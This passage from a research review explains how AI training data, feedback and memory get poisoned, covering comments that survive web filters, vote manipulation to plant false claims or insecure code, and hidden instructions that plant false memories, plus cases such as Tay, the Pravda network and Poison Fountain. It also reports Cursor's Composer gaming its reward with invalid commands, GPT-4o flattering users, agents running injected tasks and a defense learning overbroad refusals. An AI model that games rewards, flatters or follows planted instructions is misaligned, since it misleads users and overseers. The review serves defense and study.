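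It could be much lower still. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite failed comments over several rounds, with the filters' results as feedback, and the comments did not survive significantly more often. This suggests that whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. The language filter, for instance, removes most pages because of the language their owners write in. An attacker could therefore run the public filters on archived pages and comment only on those that pass. If the pages kept passing, a few hundred comments might be enough.

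Other factors make the attack harder than the estimate implies. According to an appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, let people post without an account. Those totals do not fit the number of pages in the main text, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Graf and colleagues posted successfully to a copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform, on their own machine with its default settings, but real sites may also use spam filters and moderators, which can't be detected from a stored page. The crawler must then return after the comment appears and before anyone deletes it.

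The figure of 250 also comes from an experiment with longer documents, about 34 times the length of a 37.5-word comment (about 50 tokens). If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 34 times as many comments. No experiment in either paper shows which matters more at that length.

Anyone can buy advertisements that put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages. About 93% of the slots were empty containers, because the crawler stores a page without running the scripts that fill them. Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots filled, but about 76% of the ad units held their content in a frame from another site, which browsers hide from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable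 text, all of it automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than text written by an advertiser.

### Whether filters recognize poison

A filter could remove most poisoned pages while keeping honest ones. To test this, Graf and colleagues measured how often pages survived filtering with their natural comments and with inserted comments in their place. The survival rate was 7.2% with natural comments and 5.5% with inserted ones, and they conclude that the replacement has no significant effect. The poisoned pages survived about a quarter less often, but a filter that distinguished poison from honest text would have produced a much larger gap. One inserted comment that passed every stage claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Since a short comment is a small part of most pages, the comparison is partly a test of whether comments affect the filters at all.

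*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether whole documents survive filtering. Some website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers use a service called Poison Fountain to feed the crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three annotators found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code. A public pipeline for filtering code kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Errors were almost as common in the code that passed, at 65.2%. The paper also compared poisoned examples from three published attacks with their clean originals, and survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

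These results support the claim that filters don't screen for intent, and other evidence suggests that they don't reliably screen for quality either. The same researchers filled web pages with meaningless text generated by a simple word-prediction program, and 91.9% passed the filters of FineWeb, a public dataset built from Common Crawl. Without punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. This moved 5% to 7% of the pages from below the usual threshold to above it, depending on the classifier.

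These preferences come from the examples developers use to train a classifier. *Gaperon* (2025) explains that one popular classifier learned to distinguish ordinary web text from artificial instructions and well-rated answers on a question-and-answer forum. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes another that learned to associate quality with short texts. An attacker who knows a classifier's preferences can write poisoned text to match them.

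Filters can still catch poison that isn't made to look natural. The attack in *Winter Soldier* (2025) used machine-generated poison of this kind, and a quality classifier marked every example as low quality. Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, which removes some kinds of poison more than others. Graf and colleagues found that a claim that one company is better than another survived rephrasing in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1.2%. When the poison was a harmful answer after a trigger, the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A developer who rephrased everything would therefore remove most of the backdoors that need only 250 documents in the laboratory, but leave many fluent false claims.

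The simulations also agree with the few cases in which researchers have traced real text. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that were deliberately serving nonsense or errors to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched FineWeb's data from two earlier crawls, which had captured 36 pages from one of these sites. One of those pages had reached the finished dataset, about as many as their copy of the filters predicted.

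### What poisoned comments do to a model

Text that reaches the training set may still have little effect. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text, with poison that favored one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers, trained on 40 and tested on the other 20. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer than to the same answer with the names swapped, so 50% means no preference. After pretraining, they trained the models on clean conversations.

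The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model parameters | 0.001% poison, pretrained | 0.001% poison, after post-training | 0.1% poison, pretrained | 0.1% poison, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

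At a share of 0.1%, the poison raised the largest pretrained model's score by 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. At 0.001%, it still raised that score by 11 points. The effect at this lower share grew with model size, perhaps because each larger model trained on more text, which contained more poison in total.

Post-training removed most of this effect, especially in the larger models, where only 2.6 of the 19 points remained. That may be little more than noise, since a tenth as much poison left 3.3 points. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked questions and answers, which makes the poison harder to spot, no effect remained in the largest model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had earlier found a consistent bias after post-training at the same 0.1% share, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies differ in training data, wording and post-training, so it is hard to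 say which result would apply to a commercial model.

The amounts of poison are also large for a commenter. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the survival rates in the HalfLife estimate, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the dataset. The experiment repeated the same 40 texts many times. A pipeline that removes repeated paragraphs, as the first Dolma pipeline did, would delete most of the copies, so an attacker would have to vary the wording.

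### Filtering by where text came from

Poison that can't be detected from a text's content might be detectable from its source. Graf and colleagues suggest that text extractors treat comments separately from the main text, either removing them or filtering them more strictly. This would do little harm on most sites, but it would damage forums and question-and-answer pages, where strangers write the useful part. They also propose giving less weight to pages that let people post without an account, which by their figures make up less than 1% of crawled pages.

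Neither measure stops an attacker who owns the site. Checking a domain's ownership history would help, because developers could hold back pages from any domain that had changed hands since the last crawl. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls for ways to detect when a trusted site has come under someone else's control. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point to public discussions of anti-AI tools, where all three poisoned sites that they traced into Common Crawl had appeared. Developers could watch such discussions and block the poisoned sites that appear in them, but this would miss attackers who keep quiet.

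Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. Common Crawl's archive makes this possible for pages crawled more than once. But new comments are normal on a popular blog, so the comparison has the same weakness as a drift detector. Carlini and colleagues note that there is no realistic limit on how much a web page may honestly change between versions, and that nobody has a trusted copy of the web to compare with.

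The comparison would be more informative across many sites. If the same claim about an aircraft maker appeared under hundreds of unrelated blog posts within a month, the pattern would be suspicious even if each comment looked ordinary. Treating repetition as suspicious reverses the rule in some learning firewalls and in one of Carlini and colleagues' suggestions, which is to trust information more when it appears in many places. To choose between the two rules, a developer would have to know who wrote each passage, which a page's address doesn't reveal.

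Outsiders don't know how much of this commercial developers already do. Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline, Dolma 3, because it is public, and results vary widely between pipelines. The same Poison Fountain text passed one public set of filters 0.1% of the time and another 50.8% of the time. Companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or store, and they may use stricter filters, license more of their data or remove comments altogether. A company could use the code that Graf and colleagues released to insert test comments into its own stored pages and measure how many reach its training set, without posting anything on the web.

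## Experiments on systems that learn from their users

Someone who posts poisoned comments on blogs has to hope that a crawler finds them and that filters keep them. Users of a chatbot, an online shop or a code editor face neither obstacle, because the company that runs the service already records what they do and may train on it.

### What users supply

Users can influence a system in several ways. A developer can train a chatbot on past conversations, so that users, like people who write web pages, write part of the text the model learns to predict. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can turn the votes into rewards, numbers that the model is trained to increase. A recommender system, which picks the products or videos each person sees, learns from clicks, purchases and star ratings. A code editor that suggests the next lines of a program can learn from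 which suggestions programmers accept. An assistant can also keep notes in a memory that it reads in later conversations, which changes its behavior without changing the model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from conversations, treats stored memory and changes to the model's parameters as the two ways of making feedback last.

Some of these cases resemble Kloft and Laskov's retraining detector, whose current center determines which data it learns from next. A code editor that retrains every few hours is very similar, because its current model determines which suggestions programmers see and therefore which responses it learns from. A frequently updated recommender has the same loop, as does an agent with memory, since its notes affect what it does next and then writes down. Votes on a chatbot fit less well if the developer collects them for months and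 trains one new version. Old conversations used as training text are closer to pretraining on the web.

A vote is a kind of label, but it comes from the same stranger who wrote the prompt, so it provides no independent check. Votes do limit the attacker, because a chatbot's user cannot write the response and can upvote only answers that the model gives. The spammer in Barreno and colleagues' example had the opposite limit and could write the message but not choose its label.

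### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Many recommenders predict what a person will like from the behavior of similar people. Suppose a shop estimates how a customer would rate a novel by averaging the ratings of the 20 most similar customers who have rated it. A new novel has five honest ratings, which average two stars. An attacker opens 15 accounts, rates popular books the way this kind of reader does, and gives the novel five stars from each account. The estimate rises to (5 × 2 + 15 × 5)/20 = 4.25 stars. If the shop has a million accounts, the attacker controls only 0.0015% of them but wrote three quarters of the ratings that determine this estimate.

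In a shilling attack, an attacker adds fake user profiles to a recommender system to promote or demote an item. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) explains that this is possible because recommenders are open to whatever data their users enter. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), a fake profile contains a rating for the target item, plus ratings of "filler" items that make it resemble a real customer's profile. The same paper reports that researchers have experimentally attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp this way, and that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported real attacks. Most published attacks use many fake accounts, but *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) studies an attacker who has only one.

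*The Like Trap* (2026) examines an attack that relies on the victims' own likes. The recommender shows each user ten posts per round and favors posts similar to ones the user has liked. The attacker plants posts designed for five successive stages. In an experiment where language models played the users, posts from the first two stages collected many likes in rounds 1 to 100. Posts from the third stage reached users in rounds 50 to 150, those from the fourth in rounds 100 to 200, and those from the fifth mainly after round 100. The order was similar across models, though their behavior differed in detail.

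This resembles Carlini's series of blended pictures, in which each step made the next one believable. Kloft and Laskov's center stops moving when honest points pull it back as hard as malicious ones push it, but nothing similar holds back a user's feed unless the user keeps liking other things. The experiment doesn't show whether people would follow the same path, because a language model told to act as a user may like posts more predictably than a person would.

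### Votes that plant false claims

Early experiments on poisoned ratings gave the attacker more control than an ordinary user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the ratings that teach a model which responses people prefer, so that the model complied with harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They found this kind of backdoor significantly harder to plant than earlier kinds. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models and found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share of preference data and the attack's effect. They also found that larger models were not always more resistant.

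In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues restricted the attacker to writing prompts and voting on the answers, so the model has to produce a false answer before the attacker can upvote it. If the model gives that answer with probability p and the attacker upvotes it each time, the average push toward it in the simplest form of reinforcement learning is proportional to p(1 − p). The push is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 25 times as large as at p = 0.01, because at p = 0.01 there is seldom a false answer to upvote. At p = 1 it is zero, because the model has nothing left to learn. Hillel and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that make a model choose at random between a true statement and a false one. GPT-5 gave the false one 43% of the time, and the smaller model Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47%.

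They then trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated responses, 200 of them from the attack and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The false claims were about an invented animal called a wag. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the poisoned prompts. The test questions did not include the random-choice instruction. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

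The attack also worked with false financial news. The share of poisoned choices rose from 34% to about 81%, though the high starting point means the model was already guessing. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones (ε ≈ 1%), the share of poisoned choices was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. They argue that ordinary votes mostly concern other subjects and do little to counteract the poisoned ones. Fu and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning depends on the proportion of poisoned examples, but this does not necessarily contradict the conclusion, since the proportion and the number rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

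The results were much weaker when the model answered freely. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its earlier answers about the wag and the financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answers 16% of the time. But with only the original 200 poisoned examples, it used an insecure way of connecting to a website in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

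The training method also mattered. The first attack used KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings, and a repeat used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The paper describes the effects as comparable, but with DPO the model chose the false answer in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of free answers, compared with 51% and 65% under KTO. The experiments therefore show that ordinary votes can give a model a preference, especially for insecure code, but are weak evidence that a few hundred votes could make a commercial chatbot assert false facts.

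An attacker who only wants to make the ratings useless would need to corrupt a much larger share of them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that one sixth to one third of the preference labels had to be corrupt before the reward signal fell by half. But the usual accuracy measure barely changed, so a developer relying on it could miss even this much corruption.

### Retraining on accepted suggestions

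Cursor, a code editor, has one of the fastest training loops described publicly. Its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025). The company releases a new version, records which suggestions programmers accept, and trains the next version on those responses. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to rate responses, and release a new model only every few months.

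In a simplified version of the reward that they give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make the suggestion when p is above 25%. Now suppose honest programmers accept an insecure line of code 10% of the time, and an attacker accepts it every time. If the attacker sends a share ε of the requests in that situation, the average acceptance rate is 0.1(1 − ε) + ε, which exceeds 25% when ε is above one sixth. For a situation that arises a thousand times a day among honest users, the attacker would need about 200 requests. The other 400 million don't enter the calculation, except insofar as the model generalizes from similar code.

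The real reward is more complicated, and the attack can work only if the model sometimes shows the insecure line. Honest programmers who reject the line counteract the attack, as honest points do with the detector. Fast retraining lets an attacker test attempts several times a day, but it also brings in the honest rejections sooner. Neither effect changes the share the attacker needs. A greater risk may be that honest programmers accept insecure code because they don't notice the flaw.

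Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported in March 2026 that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. Before each release, the company tests for significant regressions.

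Even without an attacker, the rewards had unwanted effects. Cursor used to discard any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem because they were monitoring how often the model edited code. They changed the reward in both cases.

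### Notes that outlast the conversation

An assistant's memory can spread one malicious document's influence over many conversations. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested documents with hidden instructions to store a false claim about the user, such as a preference for some brand. The attacker has no access to the memory or to later conversations. In 500 attempts to change how assistants would respond in conversation, GPT-5.5 stored the false claim 99.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64.2% of the time. In 200 attempts to change the actions of an assistant that uses tools, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistants in these tests decided what to store, and the rates were lower when a separate program managed the memory.

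A stored note matters only if the assistant retrieves it later. A retrieval program selected the false note for 90% to 98% of later questions on the same subject, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated questions. When every stage was counted, the attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41% to 74% of cases with related questions, depending on the model, and its actions in 3% to 66%. For unrelated questions, the figures were 5% or less.

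Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chatbot websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the test shows that the method transfers to real products but not how often a new attack would work. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier study, which claimed over 95% success in planting notes, for testing largely in idealized settings.

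Poisoning an agent's memory works less well when the memory already holds honest history. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted one poisoned passage into the first of a series of tasks and tested an agent with five different memory systems. When a program had refined the poison for each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% to 46% of later tasks. They then ran a more varied series of tasks in which the memory already held about 48 honest conversations. The rate fell between zero and 5.3%, and for all five systems it was lower than in the same series with an empty memory. Honest notes compete with the poisoned one for retrieval, so dilution helps here. But with Memora, the attacker still got the desired behavior at least once in 45% of the runs.

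Poisoned notes can also multiply, because an agent that follows one may record the task in a new note containing the same instruction. With the A-MEM system and the refined poison, 63% of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these copies. The agent thus helps the attacker, much as Kloft and Laskov's detector does when it moves its own region toward the attacker's next point. Deleting the original note would leave the copies in place.

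*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defense that examines harmful episodes and stores rules in memory to prevent them from happening again. After one attack added an outsider to a private channel, the defense should have learned to ignore such requests when they come from untrusted text. Instead, it can learn a rule so broad that the agent also refuses legitimate invitations, which is an availability attack in Barreno and colleagues' terms. Wrongful refusals fell as honest use continued, though the rule stayed in memory.

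### When honest feedback shifts a system

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that retrained every night on their own work, in 127 runs of up to a year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly simulated shopping, and a judge decided which attempts to use as lessons. One version of the judge, a model that read the user's reaction, counted polite thanks as success. Three of its five runs collapsed after training on failed attempts it had accepted this way on the first night. A later version checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs did nearly as well as models that learned from the true outcomes. Their performance then declined because they had too few lessons, although the lessons were still accurate.

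Across 97 runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end worse (rank correlation −0.81). Polite users can contaminate training data as an attacker would. In a customer-service test, the judge read reactions correctly, but 80% of its lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The customers could not see whether the agent had done the job, so even a correct reading of their reactions could not reveal the failures.

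Even deserved praise can teach an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked an agent to read a file and carry out the task described in it, then praised the agent for doing so. Later, the user asked only for a report on a new file, into which an outsider had inserted a similar task. On average, agents that had written their own instructions from the praised sessions carried out the outsider's task 14 to 49 percentage points more often than before, depending on the model. For agents whose parameters changed through reinforcement learning, the increase was 3 to 39 points. In the largest case, 12 praised sessions raised the rate from 4.7% to 53.5%.

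Every praised session contained a task the user had authorized, so nothing taught the agent to refuse unauthorized ones. Kearns and Li found the same problem for learners that receive examples of only one class. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding sessions in which the user praised the agent for leaving an unauthorized task alone. The attack rate for one model fell from 35.8% to 5.8%. Adding the same number of sessions without any embedded task left it at 35.0%, so more data helped only when it included the missing kind of example.

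The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

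Suppose the main reward rates a frank answer one point above a flattering one. A new reward based on votes favors flattery by 0.6 points, and another change favors it by 0.5. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but it scores 0.1 points lower when developers combine them.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised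 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI did not mention an attacker in its account. But if a group of accounts had upvoted flattery to make ChatGPT more agreeable, the votes would have looked much the same, and the update would again have passed a trial that measured what users liked. The evidence against the update came from people who judged the model on something other than popularity. The case also complicates the distinction between drift and attack, because the feedback was honest and OpenAI still did not want the model to follow it. Restoring the old version was right whoever had caused the change. The cause matters more afterwards, because a developer should discard an attacker's votes but may only need to give honest ones less weight.

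### Whether safeguards answer the objection

Few deployed models seem to update without checks. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's description of the industry supports this, and so does OpenAI's statement that it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even Cursor tests each version of Composer before releasing it. An attacker cannot shift such a model, wait an hour and shift it again, as they could with a detector that updates unattended. How much these checks protect a model depends on the particular safeguard.

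Developers can reduce the number of poisoned votes by limiting how many they train on from each account. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 200 poisoned examples in Hillel and colleagues' main test. That would stop one careless user but not someone who can open accounts cheaply. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for votes that arrive at regular intervals or in bursts, and for sudden shifts such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. A patient attacker could avoid these patterns, and *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that a gradual campaign of upvotes might shift a model without any inside access.

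Giving more weight to trusted voters requires a way to measure trust. Consistency is a poor measure, because an attacker who always votes for the same claim is perfectly consistent. Weighting votes by consistency can also change what a model learns from honest people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two collections of ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those raters were presumably careless, but others may have held unusual views.

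Training doesn't need users' votes when a program can check the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a training method called GRPO uses a fixed rule to score each answer, outsiders have no place to insert false preferences. This works for arithmetic and for code that must pass a test, but no rule can determine whether advice is tactful.

Tests before release catch broad damage better than narrow damage. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns the subject an attacker has poisoned, and the developer tries the new model on 50,000 conversations, there is about a 61% chance that none of them touches the subject. The GPT-4o update affected ordinary conversations and still passed, because no test measured flattery. Rolling back the model limits the damage once somebody notices, but the next version will learn from the poisoned votes again unless somebody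 removes them from the company's records.

Checks before release protect least against poisoned memory, because an assistant can store a note and act on it in its next conversation with no release in between. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that the settings that make memory useful, such as storing and retrieving notes readily, also make it easier to poison. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, warnings in an assistant's standing instructions helped some models but not others. One carefully tuned warning cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false notes to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attack was adapted to the warning. An operator could instead ask the user to approve each new note, but this would work much better for a note about exporting files to an unknown address than for one about a favorite brand.

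## Reported attempts to poison AI systems in public use

A chatbot can repeat a planted falsehood that it did not learn in training. Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval, in which a program searches the web when a question arrives and adds text from a few pages to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from that text. Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the chatbot stops repeating the falsehood once the page disappears or the search no longer finds it. A falsehood learned in training is stored in the parameters, so the chatbot can repeat it with web search switched off, long after someone deleted the page. News reports often call both cases poisoned training, but a false page that a chatbot fetched while answering is not evidence that anyone poisoned its training.

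### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with a teenage persona, on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016. In less than a day it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists, CNN (2016) reported, and Microsoft took it offline. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is over 4,000 tweets an hour, too many for people to review.

Users found that Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, would post any text they sent with the phrase "repeat after me". Copying a sentence requires no learning, so these tweets are evidence of a badly designed feature but not of poisoning. Other users got Tay to agree with hateful statements, which a chatbot can also do without learning, by responding to what the user has just written.

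Tay may also have learned from its users. CNN described it as picking up new language from conversations, and Tay's website claimed that it got smarter the more people chatted with it, as International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* recounts. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. If so, its replies should have become more hateful as the day went on, even to people who had never raised hateful subjects. Checking this would require a record of Tay's updates. Microsoft said that a coordinated attack had exploited a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not explain what the vulnerability was. It is therefore confirmed that users manipulated Tay, but only possible that they poisoned its training.

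### The president who died of rabies

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. The statement appeared in Search Assist, a feature that writes short summaries above the search results. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members invent news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. One of the group's posts claimed that Trump caught rabies when Vice President JD Vance bit him, and that Vance had died two days earlier at the age of 205. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the group r/poison, reports that it began in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

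DuckDuckGo's Search Assist summary linked to an article on a site called WKNA49 and to an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). According to a press report in that entry, WKNA49 had published a Reddit group's story as if it were real news. DuckDuckGo confirmed the attack, saying that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and corrected the result.

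The evidence points to retrieval rather than training as the source of the false answer. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web and writes a brief answer from what it finds. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo uses models from companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Reporters noticed the answer within 18 days of Trump's supposed death. For training to be the cause, in that time one of those companies would have had to train a model on the story and release it, and DuckDuckGo would have had to adopt it.

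Some accounts don't distinguish poisoned training data from poisoned input data. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes the incident to "poisoned training or input data", although the evidence fits only poisoned input data.

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that an attacker doesn't need to publish much material to influence what an AI system reports about a topic. The false story that Trump had died of rabies had almost no competition, because nobody had written that he did not have rabies. A search for the story would therefore find the pages that claimed it was true.

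### The Pravda network

The largest reported campaign is the work of the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper of that name. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Viginum, a French agency that tracks foreign influence operations, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*.

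The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, suggested in February 2025 that the sites were written more for AI systems than for human readers. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for this (LLM stands for large language model). In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, members of the project write more cautiously of a "potential intent". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His speech is better evidence of intent, but it describes an ambition and does not establish what the network's operators wanted.

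NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time and gave no answer another 18% of the time. They also reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza turned this into a claim about training in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The audit could not support that claim because it looked only at the chatbots' answers.

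The 33% rate is nearly the same as one reported for a different Russian operation, Storm-1516. According to Lawfare, a website on law and security, a NewsGuard audit from July 2024 found that ten chatbots repeated that operation's claims 31.75% of the time. Because the two rates are so close, the 33% may depend more on how chatbots of that period handled such questions than on how many articles the Pravda network published.

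*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, got a much lower figure than NewsGuard. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for 416 answers in all. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and just four of those used the links to support the claim. The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording them to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

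They attribute the links to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds whatever else is there. All 34 appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

That argument doesn't seem right. Planted text should have the most influence where honest text is scarce, so a successful campaign would show up mainly on obscure subjects, and a network that publishes millions of articles can cover many of them. The researchers accept that someone may create a data void deliberately. They make a stronger practical point, which is that few people ask questions this specific, so few will encounter the network's claims this way.

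The audit can't rule out training as a source of the false answers either. At least 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. The researchers consider it unlikely that the chatbots made these answers up, partly because several chatbots gave the same false answer to the same question. But the chatbots could also have agreed because they had trained on the same false web pages or retrieved the claim from some other site. The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary websites, where an answer can draw on both training and a live search. Repeating the questions with search switched off would have helped to separate the two.

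In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe training a model for 34 European languages, mostly on public web collections. They blocked websites on official lists of propaganda sources but still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and propaganda against Ukraine. So they had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

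Propaganda does reach web training data, but Bergmanis and colleagues do not trace any of it to the Pravda network or to an attempt to influence AI. Their remedy also removed honest Russian writing about war and history, since a document's topic can show that propaganda is common in that area but not who wrote the document.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty code to crawlers, launched in January 2026. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, where crawlers will find them but people won't notice them. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and states a wish to damage it. The claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies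 rests on one anonymous source, who spoke to the news site *The Register*.

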